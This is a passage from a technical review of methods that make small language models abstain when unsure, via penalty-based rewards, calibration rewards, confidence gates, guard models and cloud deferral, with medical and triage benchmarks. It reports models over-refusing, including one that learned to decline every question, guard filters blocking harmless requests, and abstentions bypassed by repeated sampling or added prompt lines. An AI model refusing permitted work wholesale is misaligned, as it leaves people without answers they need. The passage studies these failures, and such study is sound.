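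### A separate model for each penalty

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer is too low when the question is about a child's dose. Mohamadi and colleagues vary the penalty in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation, which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. They train a separate model for each value of λ. The prompt allows the model to abstain, and a program scores its final answer. A reply in the wrong format loses a further 0.5 × λ.

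Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25,600 questions from MedMCQA, a dataset of Indian medical entrance exam questions. They also tested the model on MedQA, whose questions are long patient cases that it had not seen in training.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Coverage, MedMCQA | Selective risk, MedMCQA | Coverage, MedQA | Selective risk, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 50% | 100% | 48% |
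| 1 | 50% | 54% | 41% | 76% | 43% |
| 2 | 67% | 21% | 25% | 26% | 27% |
| 5 | 83% | 7% | 13% | 6% | 14% |

With a penalty of 10, the model declined more than 99% of the questions in both sets. The parent near a pharmacy needs a penalty of 9, so a model this small would be almost useless to them. But the selective risk was nearly the same on both sets, which suggests the model had learned more than the style of one exam.

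The model was only moderately good at choosing which questions to decline. At a penalty of 1, it declined about half of the MedMCQA questions. The version trained without a penalty answered 38% of the declined questions correctly, compared with 50% of the whole set. More than a third of the abstentions therefore withheld an answer that this version got right, although some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses.

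Each model also has one built-in level of caution, but the two parents in the earlier example need different thresholds, 0.9 and 0.5. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train a single model that adjusts to a penalty stated in the prompt, using Qwen3.5-4B and mathematics problems. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties from 0 to 10, compared with 34 for separately trained models. The single model behaved much like one trained on the average penalty. An app could store several versions and choose between them, but each full copy takes up gigabytes.

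### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to train the model to state a confidence that the app can compare with any threshold. Small models usually claim to be about 95% sure of everything, and ordinary rewards give them no reason to do otherwise. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason, answer and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward:

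reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. Suppose the answer has a 40% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.9, its average reward is 0.4 − (0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81) = −0.09. If it states 0.4, the average is 0.4 − (0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16) = 0.16, and no other stated confidence gives a higher average for this answer. In general, a model that states its true chance p of being right gets an average reward of p², so it also increases its reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

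Some measures of calibration are unsuitable for this training. With a logarithmic score, a model could get a higher reward by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0 than by making an honest attempt with a 50% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, on 20,000 questions with accompanying paragraphs, and removed necessary facts from some of the paragraphs. The trained model had an expected calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for right answers, and nearly the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). On six unfamiliar datasets, its calibration error was 0.21 against 0.46, and its AUROC was 0.68 against 0.50. Its confidence was therefore still far off on new subjects, and the developer would have to correct it with a fitted curve.

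RLCR lets the app apply a threshold of 0.9 for one parent and 0.5 for the other with a single model. But Mohamadi and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems where wrong answers carried a penalty, their separately trained models scored higher than a model of this kind with the matching threshold.

### Declining and naming what is missing

A model that says only "I don't know" gives little help to a parent who forgot to mention their child's weight. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to decline and then name the missing information. One of their examples asks for x² + y without defining y, and the right response is to point out that y is undefined.

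The model first studied 4,600 worked examples written by DeepSeek-V3. It then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable, with these rewards (plus one point for following the format):

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
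| "I don't know" and the right missing fact | −1 | 1 |

A second model with 3 billion parameters judged whether the fact the trained model named as missing matched a reference. On a test of about 2,900 questions, the trained model declined 68% of the unanswerable ones, up from 9%, and correctly named what was missing in 55%, up from 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, declined 52% and correctly named what was missing in 47%. The trained model's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49% to 57%, and its false refusals rose from 19% to 20%.

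Most of the test questions came from the same sources as the worked examples, which probably inflates the result. On Abstain-QA, which the model had not seen in training, it declined 40% of unanswerable questions, up from 30%. Prompting also achieved much of the effect. With five examples in its prompt, the untrained model declined 59% of the unanswerable questions in the main test and named the missing fact in 44%, with 23% false refusals. A developer should try prompting before paying for training.

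The penalty for declining answerable questions matters a great deal, because without it the model declined 36% of them, along with 82% of the unanswerable ones. But the penalty also encourages guessing, a drawback that Liang and colleagues do not discuss. On an answerable question, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1, so the model scores better by guessing even when it has learned nothing about the subject. This reward suits questions that leave out necessary information, such as a child's weight, but not questions about a medicine the model has learned little about.

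### Too much abstention or none

Small changes in the reward for "I don't know" can make a model decline every question. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward r for "I don't know". Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right is above (1 + r) / 2. They trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3-4B on about 8,000 MedMCQA questions, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The last two columns of the table give the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

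| Reward r | Answering pays above | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's collapse is clear. Its starting accuracy helps explain the collapse. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right and 53.2% wrong when it had to answer, which would earn it −0.06 per question. Declining everything would earn it 0, so at that accuracy a model that can hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best by never answering. Qwen3-4B got 67.5% right, which would earn it 0.35, more than the 0.3 it would earn by declining everything. A developer can make this comparison before training. In the top row, declining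 never earns more than answering, because even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

Once a model declines every question, the habit can be hard to reverse. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of sampled answers. If all eight answers are "I don't know", they earn the same reward and the model gets no signal to try again. A model that still attempts some problems can recover. On logic puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easy problems partway through training but only 10% by the end, according to Mohamadi and colleagues. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything.

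The opposite failure occurs when a model abstains too rarely for training to reward it. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite wrote "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its answers before training. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight answers would contain an abstention to reward, and after training the model never declined. Jha and colleagues then tried teaching it the phrase before reinforcement learning, using a set of examples in which they replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with r = −0.5, it answered 35% of the problems correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined the other 39%.

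The paper describes this as halving the errors for a loss of about 10 points of accuracy, which is true compared with the untrained model. But reinforcement learning without the added examples, at r = −0.25, gave 66% right and 34% wrong. The model that had learned to abstain was wrong in 43% of the answers it gave, so it would be a worse adviser even on the questions it answered.

The training a model gets before reinforcement learning can matter as much as the reward. With r = 0, Granite declined 78% of the medical questions after reinforcement learning alone, 73% when it was first trained on the random examples, and 7% when it was first trained on R-Tuning labels. Jha and colleagues attribute R-Tuning's weak results to the share of "I don't know" answers after the first stage, about 60%. This explanation fits the mathematics results but not the medical ones, where the final model rarely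 declined.

Rewarding abstention too early can also stop a model from learning. *KARL* (2026) points out that if a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, training favours abstention whenever it is rewarded more than an error. The model may then give up on hard questions that it would have learned to answer with more attempts. KARL therefore rewards only right answers at first and adds a reward for abstention in a second stage.

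### Abstention inside the weights

Despite these problems, trained abstention has the advantage of being part of an offline model's weights. Someone who downloads only the model file and opens it in llama.cpp still gets it, but not the app's fitted curve, threshold or question about whether a pharmacist is nearby. A separate gate is easier to adjust, but it protects only people who use the app that contains it. Trained abstention also needs no second run of the model, which saves time and battery on a phone.

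A model trained to say it does not know can still fail to do so in use. Quantization can change which questions a model answers, so the publisher has to test abstention in each compressed version. Further training by someone else may also weaken abstention, as the last stage of Tülu 3's training did. Users can get around an abstention by asking again, because a model that picks its words partly at random may answer on a later attempt. When Mohamadi and colleagues repeated each logic puzzle up to 64 times until the model answered, abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Most of the added answers were right, but the share of wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%.

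The publisher of a bare model also has to choose one penalty for everyone who downloads it. For a general-purpose model, a penalty of 1 seems more defensible than the 9 that suits the parent near a pharmacy. With a penalty of 10, Qwen3-1.7B answered almost nothing, and people would probably replace such a model with one that always answers.

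## How to decide outside the model whether to show its answer

A gate is the part of the app that decides, after the model has written an answer, whether to show it to the user. Unlike training, a gate doesn't change the model, so a developer can adjust the threshold without changing the weights. Small models hardly respond to a threshold written into the prompt, although that would be even easier to set up.

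### A threshold in the prompt

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to state a confidence threshold with every question. Moon instructed each model to abstain if its probability of being right was below the threshold. The test used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three stages of training, and 500 short factual questions.

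With a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Moon then added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", and abstention rose to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect, lowering abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a stricter threshold should make a model abstain more.

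Models that already abstain on more than 90% of questions have little room to abstain more. But Moon tested four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, and the higher threshold raised their abstention rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told each model how likely its answer was to be right, such as 80%, and asked whether to give that answer under a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9. The twelve versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Some models partly relied on their own judgement instead of the supplied figure, so the test doesn't completely isolate the cause. Still, an app that wrote 0.5 into the prompt for one parent and 0.9 for the other would treat them almost identically.

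### How a gate works

A gate makes the comparison in code, in five steps:

1. **Generate.** The model writes its answer, and the app holds it back.
2. **Score.** The app computes a confidence signal, such as P(True), in which the model judges its own answer.
3. **Recalibrate.** A fitted curve turns the raw score into a probability of being right.
4. **Compare.** The app compares that probability with the threshold for this user and this kind of question.
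5. **Show or withhold.** The app shows the answer, or replaces it with a question, a safe first step or a referral.

Suppose the model writes a dose for the feverish child and P(True) is 0.96, which is a log-odds of 3.18. With the values from the earlier calibration example (α = 0.5, β = −0.4), the corrected probability is σ(0.5 × 3.18 − 0.4), or 0.77. The app shows the dose to the parent with no other help, whose threshold is 0.5, and withholds it from the parent near a pharmacy, whose threshold is 0.9. Both parents have to wait until the model finishes its answer, because the app cannot take back words it has already shown.

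Moon compared this kind of gate, using recalibrated P(True), with the prompt that offered "I abstain". The table gives averages over the twelve versions.

| Threshold | Answered, prompt | Right, prompt | Answered, gate | Right, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The share of questions answered changes with the threshold under the gate but not under the prompt. At a threshold of 0.5, the gate was clearly more useful, mostly because it answered far more questions, not because it was noticeably better at choosing which to answer. At 0.75, the difference was too small to tell which was more useful. Moon fitted the gate's curve on labelled answers to these same questions, using cross-validation so that no answer helped to calibrate itself. A developer cannot do this for questions that users have yet to ask.

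### Trying again before giving up

A gate can have the same model try a question again before deferring to a person. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) designed such a gate in *HARISSA* for devices that never contact a larger model. Qwen3.5-4B first answers directly, and a probe on its activations at the end of the answer estimates the chance that the answer is right. If that chance is too low, the app discards the answer and has the model reason at length before answering again. If the second answer also scores too low, the question goes to a person.

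| Method on MedQA | Right | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 78.8% | 9.8 s |
| Always reason first | 86.2% | 81.0 s |
| HARISSA, without deferral | 85.7% | 33.0 s |

The model reasoned on only 29% of the questions and kept nearly all of the gain. The times are for a data-centre graphics card, and a phone would be slower.

With deferral on, the gate passed 8.7% of the questions to a person and removed 32% of the wrong answers. Per 100 questions, it withheld about 5 wrong answers and 4 right ones. Selective risk fell from 14% to about 11%, which is still slightly too high for the parent near a pharmacy, whose break-even risk is 10%. The deferral threshold was no higher than 0.7, so a developer could set a stricter one. Alkiek and colleagues also trained the model to make its activations more informative, which raised the probe's AUROC on MedQA by 0.12, to 0.83, and hardly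 changed the answers.

A probe that reads the activations before the model writes anything had an AUROC of only 0.63 on MedQA. It would save time by skipping questions the model can't answer correctly, but on medical questions the gate has to run after the model answers.

### Better answers or better abstention

Training a model to abstain also changes its answers, so a lower error rate does not prove that it has learned when to decline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two effects. For a coverage of c:

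selective risk = r₀ / c − A − ((1 − c) / c) × D

Here r₀ is the share of all questions that the original model gets wrong. A, answering ability, is the number of wrong answers that training corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong, divided by the number of answers given. D, distinguishing ability, is the share of declined questions that the original model gets wrong.

In the hundred-question example, the model got 35 questions wrong. The gate answered 70 and declined 30, and 21 of the declined questions would have been wrong. A gate changes no answers, so A is 0, and D is 21/30 = 0.7. The formula gives 0.35/0.7 − 0 − (0.3/0.7) × 0.7 = 0.2, which matches the selective risk of 20% found earlier. If training also corrected 7 of the answers given and made no correct ones wrong, A would be 0.1 and the risk would halve to 10%.

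Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to TruthRL, the method with three-way rewards, and to a gate on the same model before training. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of factual questions. When the gate used average token probability as its signal, 59% of the answers it withheld were wrong. This rose to 85% with semantic entropy, close to TruthRL's 84%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average A of 5 percentage points.

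The proposed method, TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select), therefore trains the model only to answer correctly and then adds a gate. The table gives the average selective risk at coverage matched to each of three methods that train the model to abstain. UCPO, a newer form of reinforcement learning, adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. Both gates use a probe.

| Compared with | Its own risk | Gate on the untrained model | TAPS |
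|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL (average of three rewards) | 27.45% | 31.37% | 25.96% |
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

The risk with TAPS is 1.5 to 9.4 points lower. The middle column is also useful to a developer with no budget for training, since it shows that a gate on the untrained model beat R-Tuning and UCPO.

The lead over TruthRL is less solid. It comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS's risk was 5 points lower. On the other two models, its risk was 0.3 points higher on average. The better argument for TAPS is that it lets one model answer any share of the questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

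Training for accuracy can weaken the signals a gate uses. After training, token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy were often much worse at separating Llama's right answers from its wrong ones, particularly on two of the three datasets. A probe refitted to the trained model did better. Anyone who trains a model this way should refit the probe afterwards and, if the model will run on a phone, again after quantization.

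### A trained gate and a second dataset

A gate can use a scorer trained to judge answers instead of the model's own untrained estimate of whether its answer is right. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven and colleagues built such a scorer for Qwen3-14B, which is somewhat above the size limit for a small model. The model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. A program marked all 8,000 answers, and an adapter, a small set of extra weights, learned to predict the mark from the question and the answer. The team used another 500 questions to fit the calibration curve.

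On new TriviaQA questions, with results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 combined, the trained scorer raised average coverage from 20.2% with calibrated P(True) to 30.9% and cut the share of shown answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. At 0.65, both gates answered about 40% of the questions, but the trained one got fewer of them wrong (16% against 23%). At 0.85, the P(True) gate showed only two answers out of 2,000, while the trained one answered 21% of the questions and got 11% of those wrong. Fitting P(True) to the 8,000 marks brought no improvement, so the scorer had learned something about the answers that P(True) does not contain.

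The result did not hold on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, which are closer to what an app would receive. Terven and colleagues award 1 − t points for a right answer at threshold t, deduct t for a wrong one and give 0 for abstaining. The trained gate showed answers to 9.5% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. It scored −0.012 per question, worse than the 0 it would have scored by never showing an answer. Answers that passed the 0.85 threshold were right only 66% of the time.

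Strict marking slightly exaggerates the failure. The marking program accepted only answers that matched a reference, and a reviewer judged some of the rejected answers to be correct. Correcting those marks raised the score to −0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. But a score of zero still means the gated assistant has no net benefit, so people have no reason to use it.

Moon found a similar failure. When a curve fitted on TriviaQA was applied to PopQA, which includes questions about obscure subjects, the gate let through 29% of the answers at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than never answering. With a curve fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the gate withheld too many answers but was still useful. A developer without enough questions from real users should therefore probably calibrate on harder questions and accept that the assistant will decline more often than necessary.

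The number of labelled questions also matters. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, a gate that Moon calibrated on 100 questions did worse than never answering. With 200 it did slightly better, and with 2,540 only a little better than with 200. Raw P(True) without a curve did far worse than any of these.

### Filters for risky questions

Some developers use a second small model, called a guard model, to check the assistant's input or output. Given a message and a list of forbidden categories, it classifies the message as safe or unsafe. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, added several such checks to Qwen3-4B and tested the system on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. The model alone stopped 69% of the harmful requests and 1.5% of the harmless ones. With the checks, the system stopped 88% of the harmful requests, but also 10.5% of the harmless ones.

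Guard models screen for bad intentions or forbidden subjects and usually don't detect an incorrect dose. They could pass a polite reply that gives a parent the wrong dose of a painkiller, because neither the question nor the reply looks harmful. Llama Guard, a family of guard models from Meta, could also block too much. Its list of hazards includes specialised medical, legal and financial advice, so a filter that applied the whole list might block the questions the assistant exists to answer.

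Older guard models also performed badly on specialist subjects. *A Health-Focused Risk Taxonomy for AI* (Hewitt, Al Tamimi and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on a laptop processor. Four caught every violation of Llama Guard's own list. The best model caught 6 of 8 violations of a new list written with health professionals, which included unproven treatments and dismissing a patient's fears, and the others caught at most 2. All 27 test prompts were unsafe, so the test could not detect false alarms, and a model that always replied "unsafe" would have scored perfectly.

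Legal and financial language causes similar trouble. *Poly-Guard* (2025) includes a legal test on which the smallest Llama Guard 3 averaged 0.45 out of 1 and two versions of Google's ShieldGemma scored 0 in every category. *ExpGuard* (2026) gives the example of "haircut", which in finance means a reduction in an asset's stated value. A general filter can miss a fraudulent request that uses the word in this sense. The paper introduces a guard model, also called ExpGuard, trained for finance, medicine and law, and provides 2,275 test examples labelled by experts.

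A filter also has to be small and fast enough for the device. The best model in the health test, Granite Guardian with 8 billion parameters, took 34 seconds per message on the laptop, while the smallest Llama Guard took 2. At four bits, Granite Guardian would use most of the memory that an iPhone 15 Pro allows an app, leaving little for the assistant. Compact guards are feasible, though. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) reports a median of 4.7 seconds on a recent phone chip for a 4-bit guard that checks the actions of programs that operate a phone.

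A small classifier is probably more useful for choosing the threshold than for blocking questions. It could separate questions about doses from questions about storage, so that the app can use a different threshold for each. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen3-4B sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories. It got 28% right using only the category definitions, and 83% right with a few similar labelled examples in the prompt. Sorting questions into a handful of medical or legal categories should be easier, and the app can use the stricter threshold when the classifier has low confidence.

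### Passing a question to a larger model

If the phone has a connection, the app can send a question to a larger model on a server instead of declining it. Suppose the parent without help asks for a dose and the small model has a 70% chance of being right. Showing its answer has a value of −2 (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9), and declining has a value of −4. Sending the question to a larger model that is right 95% of the time has a value of 0.5 (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9), minus the parent's loss of privacy. Sending it is the best choice if that loss is below 2.5. For the parent near a pharmacy, declining has a value of 0, so the loss of privacy would have to be below 0.5.

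*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) includes privacy in such a calculation for assistants that carry out tasks in steps, by penalizing the amount of text sent to the server as well as time and energy. Its default rule sets two thresholds on the estimated chance of failure. Below the lower threshold, the small model acts alone. Between the two, it checks or retries once on the device. Above the higher threshold, the assistant sends the step to the larger model. If neither model's proposal passes a safety check, the assistant abstains or asks the user.

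The decision uses the same confidence signals as any other gate. *Confident or Seek Stronger* (2025) compared more than 1,500 settings and found that results depended heavily on how well the signal tracked correctness. The small model and the signal affected the spread of confidence scores more than the questions did. A developer may therefore be able to predict what share of questions the app will defer, but the failures on NQ-Open and PopQA suggest that the accuracy of the answers it shows is harder to predict.

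*Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (Huang, Park and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical guarantee for the questions that stay on the device. The small model gives a set of possible answers, and the method limits how often the set's probability of containing the right answer falls below a chosen level. But the method calculates this probability with the larger model, so the guarantee covers agreement with that model, not with the facts. If both models give the tenant the same wrong deadline, the method will not detect the error.

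Removing names from a question before sending it to a server may not hide what the user wants to do. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced names and figures with placeholders in 100 tasks, and a model on the server could still identify the user's purpose in 93% to 99% of cases. This is a problem for the tenant, who wants to keep the eviction itself private. The paper's method, PriCon, disguises a task as a different mathematical problem with the same structure, for instance by turning the distribution of medical supplies into the scheduling of computer jobs. The server then almost never guessed the purpose. This might work for the worker's pension calculation, but not for a question about a notice period, because the server can't look up a fact about a particular law if the question is disguised as a different problem.

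Other systems have the small model rewrite the question. One of them, PAPILLON, kept the quality of the reply on 85.5% of queries while revealing 7.5% of the private information, according to *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026). *Need to Know* (2026) aims to remove only the private details the task doesn't need. In the parent's question, the small model could remove the child's name but would have to keep the child's weight and the strength of the medicine.

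A hospital can sign a contract with a provider to protect patient data, although Alkiek and colleagues note that many organisations lack the lawyers, technical staff and budget for this. A parent or tenant can't do the same, so an app that can contact a server should ask permission each time, show the exact text it would send, and still give a useful referral if the user says no.

### Choosing between a gate and training

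For an app that controls its own model, a gate is the better starting point. One model can serve both parents, and the developer can correct a badly chosen threshold with an update of a few bytes. A gate also takes less computation to build. Terven and colleagues needed about 40 minutes to train each scorer but about two hours for each attempt to train abstention into the model, and those attempts gave no consistent improvement. However, Mohamadi and colleagues found that when the penalty for a wrong answer was high, models trained for that specific penalty did better than a threshold applied outside the model. Training may therefore be worthwhile when every user needs the same strict setting.

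A gate is lost when somebody opens the weights in another program, because that program needs extra code to use the curve, the thresholds and the probe, even if the publisher supplies them with the model file. Trained abstention stays in the weights, but a different prompt can undo it. Moon trained OLMo 3 to abstain according to the stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered 1% of the questions, but it answered more than 93% after Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. This was one method on one model, but other people's apps will contain similar instructions, and the publisher cannot test them all.

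Trained abstention and a gate can work together if the trained abstention is mild, as with the penalty of 1 suggested earlier for a general-purpose model. The publisher should leave stricter thresholds to the gate, because the gate cannot recover an answer that the model didn't write.

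## Medical questions

A medical assistant that defers when its confidence is low also needs to check for danger and missing facts, whatever its confidence level. Confidence estimates whether the answer is right, not how ill the person is, and it can stay high when the question leaves out the fact that decides the answer.

### When the deciding fact is missing

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested whether models detect such gaps. They took multiple-choice questions written for doctors and used GPT-4.1-mini to remove the fact most needed to answer each one. Models then answered both versions, with and without an extra option to abstain. The table gives results for AMBOSS, a private set of clinical cases. The accuracy figures come from the runs without the option to abstain.

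| Model | Right, full question | Right, fact removed | Abstained, full question | Abstained, fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23% | 21% | 39% | 40% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30% | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 33% | 7% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49% | 39% | 6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 36% | 24% | 34% |
| MedGemma 4B | 43% | 36% | 0% | 1% |

A model that detects missing information would abstain more often when a fact is removed from the question. The two smallest models did not. Qwen3-0.6B abstained often, but equally often on complete questions. MedGemma, the only model with medical training, almost never abstained. Only Qwen3-14B, which is too large to count as a small model, abstained clearly more often when the fact was missing.

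The models also chose badly which complete questions to decline. Offering the option to abstain lowered Qwen3-0.6B's share of right answers from 23% to 13%. About a quarter of its abstentions therefore replaced a right answer, the same as if it had declined at random. Qwen3-14B's share fell from 42% to 29%, so more than half of its abstentions seem to have replaced a right answer. These are estimates, since the option may have changed other answers too.

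Annotators checked 49 of the shortened questions and judged that an expert would have held back on 38 of them, for instance by ordering more tests. The Qwen model abstained on only 5 of those 38, and on 2 of the other 11.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt seems to help. It raised Qwen3-8B's abstention rate on the shortened questions from 8% to 27%, while the rate on full questions stayed at 6%. But some of the examples for shortened questions had "abstain" as the right answer, and none of the examples for full questions did. The model may have copied the examples without detecting that information was missing. A developer who tries this should use the same examples for both kinds of question.

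### Near-certainty when every answer is wrong

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the right option in 500 medical exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both older models, quantized to four bits. Llama chose the new option 16% of the time and Mistral 24%. Average stated confidence was 0.97 for Llama and 0.998 for Mistral. Llama gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 80% on 83% of the questions, and Mistral did so on 76%.

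The low abstention rates are partly excusable because the question still contained all the patient's details. A model that knew the right answer but could not find it among the options had good reason to reject "insufficient information" too. Near-certainty about a definitely wrong option is harder to excuse.

In another test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues left the questions intact and added warnings that some details might be missing. Mistral's confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, although half of its answers were wrong. The warnings were false, so they gave no grounds for lower confidence. But the result means developers cannot correct overconfidence by adding such a warning to the prompt.

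Llama's token probabilities differed sharply from its stated confidence. When the correct option was removed, the option Llama chose had an average probability of only 0.28. The most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 0.25, so either Llama gave all four almost equal probabilities or the measurement missed the token that indicated its choice.

### Confidence and urgency

Hospital nurses triage arriving patients, meaning they sort them by urgency. Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) built a triage test from the records of 4,041 emergency department visits. One language model played the nurse and another played the patient, using facts from the record. Other models then read the finished conversation and assigned one of five levels, where 1 is the most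 urgent. *ELICITED* compared these levels with those recorded at the hospital. In the last column, 0 means chance agreement, 1 means perfect agreement, and larger misses lower the score more.

| Model | Under-triage | Agreement with the recorded level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 53% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 0.30 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 41% | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 (hosted) | 37% | 0.40 |
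| Claude Fable 5 (hosted) | 41% | 0.52 |

Someone who chose a model by under-triage rate alone would miss two problems with MedGemma, which looks as safe as Claude Fable 5 by that measure. MedGemma never assigned levels 4 or 5, so it over-rated every patient who belonged there. It also could not have under-rated anyone at level 3, so all the patients it under-rated belonged to the two most urgent levels.

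Zhu and colleagues examined the worst errors, in which a model assigned level 4 or 5 to a patient recorded at level 1 or 2. Most models with enough of these errors to compare were about as confident in them as in their correct ratings, or more confident. Only GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident. With most of the open models, a confidence threshold would have let these errors through.

Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million emergency visits, which found that nurses made triage errors in 32.2% of visits but under-triaged in only 3.3%. That study used its own definition of an error, while Zhu and colleagues treat the recorded level as correct. The nurses had also seen the patients. The gap between 3% and 41% therefore doesn't fairly measure how much worse the models are, though it is too large to dismiss.

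MedGemma did better at asking questions. After ten rounds as the nurse, it had obtained 68% of the facts the patient could report, compared with 66% for GPT-5.6 and 64% for Claude Fable 5. So a small model may be more useful for interviewing a patient than for deciding how urgent the case is.

Hosted models have a similar problem with skin photographs. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, gave 318 cases to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model rated its confidence in its first diagnosis from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 4.1 to 4.2 and hardly varied between patients. They correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.18) with the confidence of three dermatologists on the same cases. A clinic that referred only the cases where a model had low confidence would miss most of the cases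 that dermatologists find hard.

The correlation alone does not prove the ratings useless, because the model can be right about cases that dermatologists find hard. Dolphin and Knowles also found that diagnoses with higher ratings matched the dermatologists' more often. But that comparison pools each model's first, second and third choices, so the pattern may mostly reflect first choices being better than third ones. Even at the top rating, only 47% of GPT-4o-mini's diagnoses matched one given by any of the three dermatologists.

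### Training medical image models to state their confidence

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, tried to train MedGemma 4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, a 2024 model, to state their confidence more accurately. They made four versions of each training question, pairing either the real image or a black one with either the original wrong options or substitutes. Each model answered every version ten times, and its share of right answers became the confidence it should state. The training also taught each model to lower its confidence by as much as its accuracy fell when a black image replaced the real one.

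Training used one set of questions, OmniMedVQA, and testing used that set and two others. The table shows calibration error (ECE) and AUROC before and after training.

| Model and test | Right after training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, OmniMedVQA | 81% | 0.15 → 0.18 | 0.63 → 0.93 |
| MedGemma, PMC-VQA | 46% | 0.45 → 0.10 | 0.53 → 0.64 |
| MedGemma, MedXpertQA | 23% | 0.66 → 0.18 | 0.49 → 0.51 |
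| Qwen2-VL, OmniMedVQA | 66% | 0.38 → 0.14 | 0.57 → 0.88 |
| Qwen2-VL, PMC-VQA | 49% | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.52 → 0.70 |
| Qwen2-VL, MedXpertQA | 19% | 0.79 → 0.31 | 0.50 → 0.49 |

The method worked very well on familiar questions and moderately well on PMC-VQA. On MedXpertQA, which requires several steps of clinical reasoning, it did no better than chance at distinguishing either model's right answers from its wrong ones. Senoglu and colleagues attribute this to the models' low accuracy there, which leaves too little signal to learn from.

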